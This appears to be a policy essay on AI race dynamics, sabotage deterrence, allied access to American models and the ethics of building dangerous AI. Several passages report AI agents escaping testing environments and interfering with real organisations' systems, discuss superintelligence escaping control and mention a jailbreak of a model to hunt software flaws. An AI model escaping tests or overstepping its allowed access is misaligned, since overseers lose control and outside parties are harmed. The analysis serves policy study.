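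Supporters can reply that a few executives make these decisions now. A parent in Lugano who thinks the canton is misusing Apertus can complain to officials or vote against them, and independent researchers can check how the developers built the model. If she dislikes what OpenAI has built, she can stop using it, but other people's use of it may still affect her.

This reply works best for projects with a clear membership and a modest purpose. Te Hiku can ask people it knows about a language they share. A model for all of Europe would serve some 450 million people who disagree about policing, religion and what schools should teach, and most of them would never hear of the body that governed it. For this reason, Siddarth and colleagues would prefer many smaller projects, within limits set by human rights. But small projects cannot easily pay for a model near the frontier, so the people with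 the most say over their AI may have to accept a weaker model.

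## Does a lead make democracies safer?

If a democracy builds only small public models, someone else still controls the most powerful systems. Supporters of an American lead think democracies are safer if Americans control those systems, because a developer that is well ahead has time to be careful. Critics think trying to get ahead is what makes the technology dangerous. A simple mathematical model partly supports both views.

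### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

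A working system is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to a rival team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D (the paper writes Δ). Once the leader has chosen its safety level, the follower has two options:

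- **Let the leader win.** This is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower on average.
- **Overtake the leader.** To do this, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − D, so winning is worth about s − D.

The follower will not try to overtake if s − D ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as D/e, up to a maximum of 1, without prompting the follower to try to overtake.

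| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, a leader that kept its safety at 0.8 would lose, because the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way is worth more to the follower than the 0.32 it would get by letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.5, where overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the follower.

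Amodei could cite the last row, in which doubling the lead removes the danger. Tegmark could cite the second, in which the same lead provides less safety because the teams are more hostile. But a policy that lengthens the lead may also increase hostility. If tighter chip controls raised D from 0.3 to 0.4 and e from 0.6 to 0.8, safety would stay at 0.5. If they raised e to 1 instead, safety would fall to 0.4, and the United States would be further ahead but in more danger. The model treats D and e as independent, so it cannot predict which would happen. It also cannot convert the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for into a value of D.

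The number of teams matters too. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two are usually closer together when there are more teams. This is an argument against a separate allied frontier model, which would add a competitor, and for Belfield's proposal to merge projects.

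The argument for an American lead is incomplete because an American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company. The United States could be two years ahead of China while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were only weeks apart, and each would still be tempted to cut corners. A national lead gives developers time to be careful only if the government, or an agreement among the companies, stops them from racing one another.

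Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the danger. With the same two hostile teams, the average risk is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and 67% if both teams know both. Better intelligence about a rival's progress could therefore make a race worse, although the model does not cover inspections that check a rival's precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, such as giving every team the same enmity and ignoring how a race develops over time. Two other omissions matter more for democracies. The model counts a working system as a success even if a government turns it on its own citizens, and it assumes that a team willing to go slowly enough can make its system completely safe.

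### A race nobody can win

Tegmark rejects that last assumption. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because everyone loses if anyone finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If even the most careful team could not reduce the chance of disaster below 50%, a lead of any length would still leave at least that much risk. He also thinks an American attempt to win virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides would then neglect safety.

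Tegmark would have each country require numerical evidence of safety before anyone could release a powerful system, as regulators already do for medicines and jet engines. Companies could keep selling AI tools that people can control, but they could not release AGI until they had that evidence. He expects the American and Chinese governments to adopt such rules out of self-interest, because neither wants a machine to overthrow it. They would then have a reason to make other countries follow the same rules.

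Supporters of a lead can reply that this works only if both governments share his pessimism. Suppose an American president believes that whoever builds superintelligence has a 20% chance of losing control of it. An American halt removes that danger if China stops too. If China carries on, the 20% risk remains and Beijing decides what happens in the other 80% of cases. The president's decision depends heavily on how likely China is to follow. Rules for commercial products would not reassure anyone who suspected a secret military project.

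The reply is logical, but it treats the 20% as fixed. In the race model, hurrying raises the risk. Fear of a rival can also make leaders accept odds they would otherwise find appalling. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10%. They compare this with the first atomic test, before which some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million.

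Some developers may hope to avoid the gamble by building a dangerous system in a sealed laboratory and studying it before deciding what to do. That hope became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment even though they were far less capable than a superintelligence would be.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that is falling behind could also attack the leader's project. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, think this threat already exists and that governments should use it to keep the peace. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

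A rival could escalate in steps:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and find out what its systems are doing.
2. Hackers or bribed employees secretly corrupt a training run, so that the model turns out badly.
3. The rival openly attacks a data centre's cooling or power supply with computer code.
4. It destroys the data centre with missiles.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

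Hendrycks and colleagues think the early steps would usually be enough. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so a developer might never realise that someone had interfered. Burying a data centre to protect it against the later steps could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The rival could also sabotage the site before it opened.

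A long American lead could be self-defeating if it gives rivals a reason to stop the project, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue. A project to build superintelligence would threaten every other government's survival if it kept control of the system, and everyone if it lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose a secret American "Manhattan Project", which satellites would easily spot. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, since armies want the abilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They want to deter bids for total dominance, but still want the United States to make more chips and use AI widely.

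To maintain deterrence, governments would need to tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, and put large data centres far from cities. They would also need to agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspections, protecting each site's secrets by reporting only whether it complied.

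The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak here because early-warning systems can detect a missile launch within minutes, but nobody can see from outside what a data centre is training. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence would be stable only if each side could both see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. Its examples of past sabotage include cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea and the Allied campaign against Nazi Germany's. None of these countries, except perhaps North Korea, could have retaliated with nuclear weapons at the time. The examples show that sabotage can delay a project, but they are poor evidence that the United States and China could sabotage each other without starting a war.

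Better AI might also remove the less dangerous ways to deter a rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing in some respects, because deterrence slows both sides down. But the paper warns that if AI made data centres very hard to hack or infiltrate, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

This form of deterrence gives allies their own reason to worry, because it would turn any data centres they host for frontier training into targets. Canada, Norway and Australia might hope to host such centres, either for American companies or for a joint project.

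### Could a leader reassure its rivals?

China would have less reason to attack an American superintelligence project if it believed the United States would not use the technology to threaten China's survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how an American government might make a promise of such restraint believable. They think adversaries might fear American domination even if the technology never made it possible, and that this fear alone could lead to war.

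A promise not to dominate others is hard to believe, because a government planning to dominate everyone would make the same promise. Spending money to prove good intentions does not help, because an aggressive government would gladly spend it to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. A penalty for breaking the promise makes it more credible, but only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 100 and the harm from a ruined reputation at 30. It would make the promise, wait until it had superintelligence and then break it. Intentions may also change. A Chinese leader who trusts one American president has no assurance about the next, or about how any president would behave with so much power.

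Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures, some of which would use existing institutions. Congress could require presidents to consult it before using force, and close the exceptions that let them hide covert operations from most of its members. The Pentagon could open secret AI weapons programmes to more oversight. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, although training does not reliably make a model follow such a document.

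More speculative measures would put something valuable at risk:

| Measure | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in another country and uses them remotely. The host can seize or destroy them if Washington breaks its promise. | A superintelligent military might take them back, and their value might look trivial beside the gains from domination. |
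| Active shields | Weapons work only in response to an attack, or switch off when they enter another country's territory. | Rivals must know that there are no unrestricted weapons, and that nobody can trick the sensors. |
| Automatic degradation | If the United States strikes first, important military systems or data centres shut down. | A false alarm could disarm a country that had done nothing wrong. |

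No American government is likely to accept the measures in this table soon, and Patell and Guest say it is far from obvious that one should. The case for the measures is stronger if China is not certain that it would be dominated. In their model, a rival compares its losses from war with its losses from being dominated. If China would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. Measures that lowered its estimate from 30% to 15% would prevent the war, even if China still did not trust the United States.

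An American lead that came with such measures would be safer than the same lead without them. The measures would also protect Americans and their allies, since a president who must consult Congress before a first strike has less freedom to misuse AI in general. Yet supporters of a lead have focused much more on lengthening it than on making it tolerable for others. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but only after it has clearly won, when China would have the least reason to believe the promise.

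### Three forecasts behind the dispute

People who disagree about whether a lead makes democracies safer often disagree first about what AI will be able to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' forecasts into three groups. Co-author Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the categories are useful even to readers who don't share that aim. The table adds what each forecast implies for a democracy.

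| Doctrine | Forecast | Value of a lead | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence comes soon and obeys whoever builds it. | Decisive, perhaps permanently | Get there first, or prevent a rival from doing so |
| Extinction | Superintelligence comes soon and escapes human control. | Small, except as time in which to arrange a halt | Stop, and get others to stop |
| Replacement | AI takes over much human work but does not overturn the military balance. | Useful, but rivals can live with it | Use AI well and regulate the harm it does |

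The first two groups both expect automated AI research to turn a small lead into an enormous one, and both accept that a superintelligence pursuing its own goals would defeat any attempt to restrain it. They disagree about whether developers will learn to control it in time. Most of Aschenbrenner's argument for winning depends on the belief that they will. If Tegmark came to share that belief, he could no longer call the race suicidal, though he might still object to one country ruling the rest.

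Sabotage makes sense on either of these forecasts, because a rival has reason to fear superintelligence whether or not its makers can control it. On the replacement forecast, countries would be in ordinary economic competition with no decisive prize, so it would be reckless to sabotage a rival or to accept a serious risk of disaster to win. Ding's emphasis on adoption fits this forecast best.

Few people fit one group perfectly. Amadori and colleagues note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet kept building AI. Amadori and colleagues share Amodei's worry that the winners could turn their AI on their own democracy.

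Protecting model weights from theft and quickly telling other governments about a serious accident are worthwhile under all three forecasts, so a government can do both without choosing among them. A crash programme to win is attractive mainly under the dominance forecast and could be disastrous under the extinction one, so a government needs considerable confidence that it can control the AI it builds before starting one.

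### What happened in 2026

Both sides gained new evidence during the year. Over the summer, leading American developers' agents broke out of tests and interfered with real organisations' systems. These incidents show that the leading companies could not always control the models they already had, and that being ahead of China had not made them careful enough to prevent this. They do not show that a superintelligence would escape.

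In September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. A staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had a similar theme.

Critics of racing can fairly say that Dario Amodei, one of the best-known supporters of an American lead, now thinks the frontier is moving too fast. Supporters can answer that only a country that is ahead can safely slow down. Amodei's second step directly concerns the race among American companies, which a lead over China does nothing to ease. But under his first step, outside evaluators can only tell a company that it is moving too fast, and the company decides whether to act on the warning.

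The United States and China also began to talk more seriously. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges during trade consultations in September as candid and constructive. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the talks cover AI's benefits as well as its risks.

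The most concrete result was an agreement to set up a direct channel for each country to alert the other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they were to take the dialogue further when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, and the two leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

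An alert channel could prevent a war if, for example, an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company and Beijing mistook the attack for a deliberate strike. Sharing test methods might help the weaker developer catch up on safety. Neither measure limits what a country may build or lets inspectors check what it is building. The talks therefore support the claim that rivals can cooperate on AI while competing, but they are not yet evidence that either country would give up an advantage.

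The Straits Times reported that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is a problem for people who, like Amodei, want a lead because it would allow time for precautions, since Trump treated the lead as a reason to avoid them.

### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from testing whether developers can control their models. Developers could publish their control methods, let outsiders try to defeat them, and repeat the test with each more capable generation. The case for a careful leader would be stronger if the same methods kept working, and Tegmark's would be stronger if they failed more often as models improved. The results could never be conclusive because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, nobody can repeatedly test the last stages of runaway progress without risking disaster.

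The leader's behaviour is easier to observe. The American government could promise that, as long as the United States was, say, a year ahead, it would hold back any model that failed certain tests. If it kept that promise even when this hurt American companies, that would be the first real evidence that a leader would slow down for safety. If it instead treated every lead as a reason to go faster, democracies would have little reason to expect a longer lead to make them safer.

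China's response matters just as much, and the two governments could test it in small steps. Each might delay one large training run for a month and let the other verify the delay. If China cooperated, that would suggest that restraint can spread, but if it cheated, the case for staying ahead would be stronger and the United States would have lost only a month. The trial would be weaker evidence of how either side would act with superintelligence almost within reach, because the temptation to cheat would be far greater.

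Evidence about how quickly better AI models lead to military power would help assess the forecast that a lead brings dominance. If better models quickly gave their owners weapons that could defeat a nuclear power, a lead would be more valuable but also more likely to provoke an attack. If building factories, testing weapons and training troops still took years, China could stay behind for a while without facing conquest, and both governments would have more time to negotiate.

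Germany, Canada and Japan can do little to change how far ahead the United States is, but they could make these tests easier to run. They could supply inspectors for a delayed training run, or hold American chips in escrow if Washington ever agreed. China might object that these countries are too close to the United States, in which case Singapore or Switzerland might be a more acceptable host.

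## Can allies rely on American models, and what do they lose without them?

America's allies have to decide how far to trust Washington. A government that adopts AI without building a frontier model is betting that American companies will keep selling it good ones, while a government that pays for its own model is betting that they won't, or that free open-weight models will be too weak. Events in 2026 tested whether allies could count on American companies to keep selling, and measurements of open-weight models help to judge whether they are a good enough substitute.

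### Two weeks in June

When Anthropic began sharing Claude Mythos Preview in April, it chose 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute also got the model and published a test of its hacking abilities. By 3 June the EU had an offer of access, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), but most other governments had no access. Then events moved quickly:

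- **Around the start of June:** Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.
- **9 June:** It released Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a public version with stricter limits on uses such as hacking.
- **12 June:** The American government ordered it to suspend both new models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched them off for everyone.
- **Also in June:** The government stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.
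- **By 28 October:** The government had lifted both restrictions.

The order to Anthropic was an export control directive. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) attributes it to the Commerce Department. The government gave no details of its security concern, according to *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Anthropic understood that officials knew of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, that would let people use Fable 5 to look for software vulnerabilities.

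LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that officials had given Anthropic only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. Two days earlier, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. It now objected that officials had used such a power without a fair process or adequate evidence.

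For years American export controls on AI had covered chips and chipmaking tools. This directive covered the use of a model, and it applied to foreign people rather than foreign countries, so it affected a German engineer working in Texas as well as a ministry in Berlin. Anthropic probably had no quick way to check the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users, which would explain why Americans lost the models too. Their loss of access may have helped the allies, because it gave American customers a reason to want the order lifted. If developers learn to check citizenship, they could obey the next directive by cutting off only foreigners.

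The immediate damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so no hospital had come to depend on it, and the directive did not cover Anthropic's older models. The restrictions lasted at most four and a half months. But the government had restricted a mass-market product over a suspected flaw that it did not describe. Allies can no longer assume that Washington will limit such orders to specialised hacking tools or to hostile countries.

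### Why Washington might do it again

In July 2025, nearly a year before the directive, Leicht argued in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* that American policy would depend on what the government thought it was trying to win. If AI is mainly a source of military power, it makes sense to guard the best models closely, even from allies whose data centres spies might infiltrate. If AI is more like oil, the United States gains by selling as much as possible. The government could also, as a middle course, sell AI only to countries that offer something in return, such as keeping out Chinese suppliers.

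He saw the Trump administration's AI plan of that month as closest to the oil view. American companies also still have strong commercial reasons to serve Europe and Japan, but the June directive shows how quickly a security worry can override those reasons.

Companies may also ration access without a government order. Asterisk points out that AI companies have to worry about rivals copying their models, criminals misusing them and a shortage of computing power to run them. All three problems give a company reason to serve trusted customers first, and in a shortage American buyers might come before foreign ones. A Spanish bank could then lose access even if the US government had made no decision to restrict Spain.

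Being a close ally offers only limited protection. Chatham House accepts that siding with one AI superpower can be the most rational choice for a country that faces an acute military threat or lacks technical skills, but warns that such a country is vulnerable if relations worsen. ECFR gives the example of the United States using its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. In November, a *Financial Times* column, reprinted in Búsqueda as *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, described Trump returning from a summit in Shenzhen and lashing out at Canada.

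Forethought suggests three ways to make a cut-off less likely. A country could host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access, use their models so widely that they could not afford to lose its business, or buy shares in them. Each would give developers a stronger reason to keep serving the country. In June, however, the company already wanted to keep serving its customers but still obeyed the government.

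The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) explains that a government that can give orders to a model's owner also controls the model, wherever it runs. Neither a data centre in Frankfurt nor a German shareholder would have exempted Anthropic from an American directive. Local data centres and shareholders could still help indirectly, if a company with a lot to lose abroad lobbied Washington harder on its customers' behalf.

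Each cut-off also gives customers a reason to look for other suppliers. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's international-studies institute (FSI), describes America's opportunity to influence how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking. This should make Washington cautious about cutting off access often, though that doesn't help the next country to be cut off.

### Dependence in wartime

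Armies have more experience than hospitals of losing a foreign supplier's help when they need it. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones loaded with explosives were heading for Russian warships in Crimea when they lost their connection and drifted ashore. Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate the service there. Gupta (2026) points out in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that Ukraine could not compel him to. Carney has since cited limits on Ukraine's access to Starlink as a reason for Canada to develop satellites independent of the United States.

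During the war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, the White House asked the American company Planet Labs to withhold its satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely. The company agreed, saying it would release some images only case by case. An ally that relied on those images to protect its own ships or troops would have had to request them individually. The government may not need a directive to restrict access if a company is willing to do so when asked.

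Iranian drones also hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, in what Gupta calls the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. These strikes complicate the case for sovereign AI, because a national model would be safe from an American directive but still vulnerable to an attack on its data centre. Copies at several sites, including some in friendly countries, would be harder to destroy. Open-weight models suit this approach because a government can store as many copies as it likes.

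Gupta also worries, more speculatively, that a supplier could secretly make a military service slower or less accurate. A delay of 200 milliseconds might ruin a strike on a moving target, and the customer might blame its own network. She gives no example of a government doing this to an ally. But an army can prepare for it by regularly testing a foreign system on a fixed set of problems to see whether its answers get worse.

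Contracts offer less protection abroad than at home. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. A court in California temporarily blocked the government's action, but an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while a parallel case continued. A foreign defence ministry that relied on an American model would not have the same standing in those courts as Anthropic.

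Other weapons also come with foreign control. India bought Rafale fighters from France even though France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, which means India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. Many governments will probably make the same decision about AI, because a good weapon with conditions may be better than a poor one without them. But a Rafale already in India can still fly if France stops cooperating, whereas a model in an American data centre may stop working the same day.

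### How far behind are the alternatives?

How much an ally loses if it is cut off from American models depends on what it can use instead. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". A country can replace an American model without losing much if the premium is small, but may have to accept whatever terms Washington sets if it is large.

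Epoch AI puts open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. The leading models have been improving by about 15 points a year on its capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. At that rate, a four-month gap is about 5 points.

It is hard to know what 5 points would mean for a tax office. The length of task a model can usually complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, is easier to interpret. If that length doubles every T months, a model L months behind the leader can complete tasks 2^(−L/T) times as long as the leader can. When L and T are both four months, the fraction is one half, so if the best American model could finish a job that takes a programmer 16 hours, the best open-weight model could finish one that takes eight.

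Other comparisons show longer lags. Britain's AI Security Institute finds that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The second figure compares countries rather than open and closed models, but it is still a useful check because most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models.

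| Comparison | Lag | Relative task length if it doubles every four months | If it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models and the frontier (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 50% | 25% |
| The same, on cyber tasks (AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months | 30% to 50% | 9% to 25% |
| Chinese and American models (80,000 Hours) | 6.5 months | 32% | 11% |

The last column shows what would happen if progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same. A follower four months behind would then manage tasks only a quarter as long as the leader's. A steady lag is therefore reassuring only if progress doesn't speed up.

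In his 2025 article, Leicht put the best open models about half a year behind. Because the methods differ, the newer figures do not show a clear trend. They suggest that American companies have not pulled far ahead, although 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

If these estimates are roughly right, a country that lost every American model tomorrow would fall about four to seven months behind. The gap would stay about that size because new open-weight models would keep appearing. This is a much smaller loss than talk of technological vassalage suggests.

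But that loss stays limited only if three conditions hold. First, someone has to keep publishing good open models. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they may eventually charge for their best models. Leicht adds that even China might restrict open models if they became too dangerous.

Second, the country needs somewhere to run the models. According to Gupta, 90% of India's AI compute runs on American servers, so an Indian ministry that switched to a Chinese open-weight model might still need an American company to run it. Third, its officials have to be willing to use a Chinese model for sensitive work. A government that won't should compare American models with the best open-weight model it trusts, where the gap is probably wider.

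### Where a few months matter

For ordinary businesses, suddenly losing access to a model is likely to do more harm than always being a few months behind the frontier. If an insurer suddenly loses the model it uses to sort claims, its staff may spend weeks adjusting instructions, checking the substitute's mistakes and apologising to customers. A tested replacement prevents most of this disruption, so the risk of such losses does little to justify spending $500 billion on an allied frontier model.

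The lag does more harm when competitors do not share it. If a German engineering company had to break each job into twice as many pieces for its model as its American competitor did, its engineers would have more pieces to check and join together. How much this mattered would depend on how much of the job the model did.

Cyber defence is different because how good a model defenders need depends on what attackers have. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If such a model appears in April and criminals get an open-weight equivalent between August and November, a bank with early access has four to seven months to find and repair weaknesses before the criminals can look for them with an equally good tool. Without early access, the bank would have to start at the same time as the criminals.

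Countries cut off from American models still get some of the benefit. When an American company uses Mythos to fix flaws in a browser or an operating system, customers everywhere can install the update. The update doesn't help with software that only one country uses, such as a Canadian province's hospital records system or the control system of a Polish power station. Someone in those countries needs a model good enough to check that software, and enough engineers to fix the flaws it finds.

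In 2017 malicious code that exploited unrepaired software spread to more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England before a young researcher found a way to stop it. Chatham House cautions that experts disagree about how much AI will worsen such threats, and that past fears of a global cyber catastrophe have not come true. It recommends that middle powers share information about attacks and form cross-border rapid-response teams. Both measures would help with or without American models, though a team that lacked the best tools would work more slowly.

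The average lag may understate the problem in this field. Anthropic's first partners began using Mythos in April, and about eight months later, around the beginning of December, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent "within months". Allies therefore have the most to gain from American access in this field, but Washington also has the most reason to restrict it here.

### Carnegie's four worlds

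Winter-Levy and his co-authors think a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. If progress is fast and the premium is large, the result is what they call Chokepoint World, in which one or a few companies have systems that others cannot easily copy. Slow progress with a large premium leads to Tiered Access. If the premium is small, the result is Transform or Die when progress is fast and Adopt for Advantage when it is slow.

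In the Chokepoint World scenario, huge amounts of compute make models dramatically better, American companies stop rivals from distilling their models, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has both the reason and the ability to restrict the best models. National security agencies would press for tighter limits as the models' military value grew, and allies would lobby for privileged access for their own agencies.

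Anthropic also asks Congress to bring about many of these conditions, to lengthen the lead over China. Allies that support tighter chip controls and a ban on distillation may become safer from China, but they also help remove the cheap alternatives that limit their dependence on the United States. They could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to American models in return.

For Chokepoint World, Winter-Levy and his co-authors suggest that some middle powers should find a position in the supply chain, or another form of interdependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. The table adds responses that would make sense in the other cases.

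| Progress | Premium | What a cut-off would cost an ally | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | A great deal, and more each year | Bargain for access with something Washington needs |
| Slow | Large | A great deal, but the leader is not racing away | Negotiate access while working with others on an alternative |
| Fast | Small | A few months, during which much may change | Reorganise quickly, get enough chips to run open models and strengthen defences |
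| Slow | Small | Little beyond the trouble of switching | Buy whatever is cheapest and train people to use it |

An allied frontier model looks most sensible in the second row, where a coalition would have time to catch up and would gain something valuable by doing so. In the first row, the coalition would gain even more but would probably catch up too late, unless it could start with far more money and chips than any government has offered. In the two rows with a small premium, it would be paying for something it could get almost for free.

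Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that supply-chain leverage is worth having in almost every future, and most of all in those where AI threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. They point out that Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. But Taiwan had decades to build its position. If AI advances quickly, a country that does not already make something essential may not have time to start. The Netherlands and South Korea can follow this advice much more easily than Spain or New Zealand.

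Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and guard against the most dangerous outcomes. A government can do some of this cheaply by keeping a tested open-weight substitute, writing contracts that let it switch suppliers, and reserving enough domestic computing power for essential services. These measures would still be useful if American models remained available.

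### Measuring the premium

Whether open-weight models are good enough may vary between countries and between uses within one country. They could be adequate for everything a Danish tax office does but dangerously weak for protecting Denmark's power grid. An international average would hide that difference, so governments need their own measurements.

Germany, for example, could choose a hundred tasks that matter to it, such as finding flaws planted in a copy of its benefits software, checking invoices and translating contracts. Every three months, officials would give the tasks to the best American model they could get and the best open-weight model they were willing to use. They would record how many tasks each model finished, what it cost and how long people spent correcting the results. If the open-weight model matched the American model's score from six months earlier, the lag on those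 tasks would be six months.

Officials would have to keep the tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. They would also need to add harder tasks as the models improved, since two models that both score 98% may differ greatly on work the test leaves out.

To judge the speed of progress, a government could follow Epoch AI's index and the length of tasks that models can complete. If the index rose by well over 15 points a year, or task length doubled in well under four months, that would suggest the world was moving towards what the first or third row of the table describes. Several impressive models in a row from different companies would be strong evidence of this, though a single one would not.

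Governments should also record how long they wait for access. The fifteen partner countries got Mythos roughly two months after Anthropic's first partners. If that delay grew to six months for a typical new model, an ally might do almost as well by waiting for an open-weight equivalent, and American promises of access would be worth little. If the delay stayed short while open-weight models fell further behind, or Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, guaranteed access would become much more valuable. Allies would then need to negotiate for it before the next directive.

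## Which ethical reasons bear on the choice?

Two governments could agree on how far open-weight models lag, how likely the United States is to cut off its allies and how dangerous superintelligence would be, and still choose different stances. They might disagree about whether it is right to build something dangerous because others will build it anyway, whose permission they need, how much power anyone should hold over others, and what they owe people abroad.

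### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

People who argue for an American lead assume that somebody will build superintelligence and conclude that it had better be a democracy. Philosophers discussed this kind of reasoning half a century ago, using weapons research as their example.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post would otherwise go to a keener chemist who would probably speed up the research.

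A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would tell George to accept. Williams doubts that this is right, and doubts even more that it is obviously right. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that people lose their integrity if they must drop their deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make doing so useful.

Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), judges a job in weapons research by its results and still finds reasons to refuse it. A scientist who turns it down can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not bother to do. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, just as each person who sells a currency makes the next person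 more likely to sell. Glover admits that, for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, these effects might not outweigh the salary.

George's case also differs from AI development because there is only one job, so by taking it he keeps the keener chemist out. When a country starts a frontier project, other developers can continue theirs. OpenAI did not stop when Anthropic started, and Chinese developers would not stop if Canada started a project.

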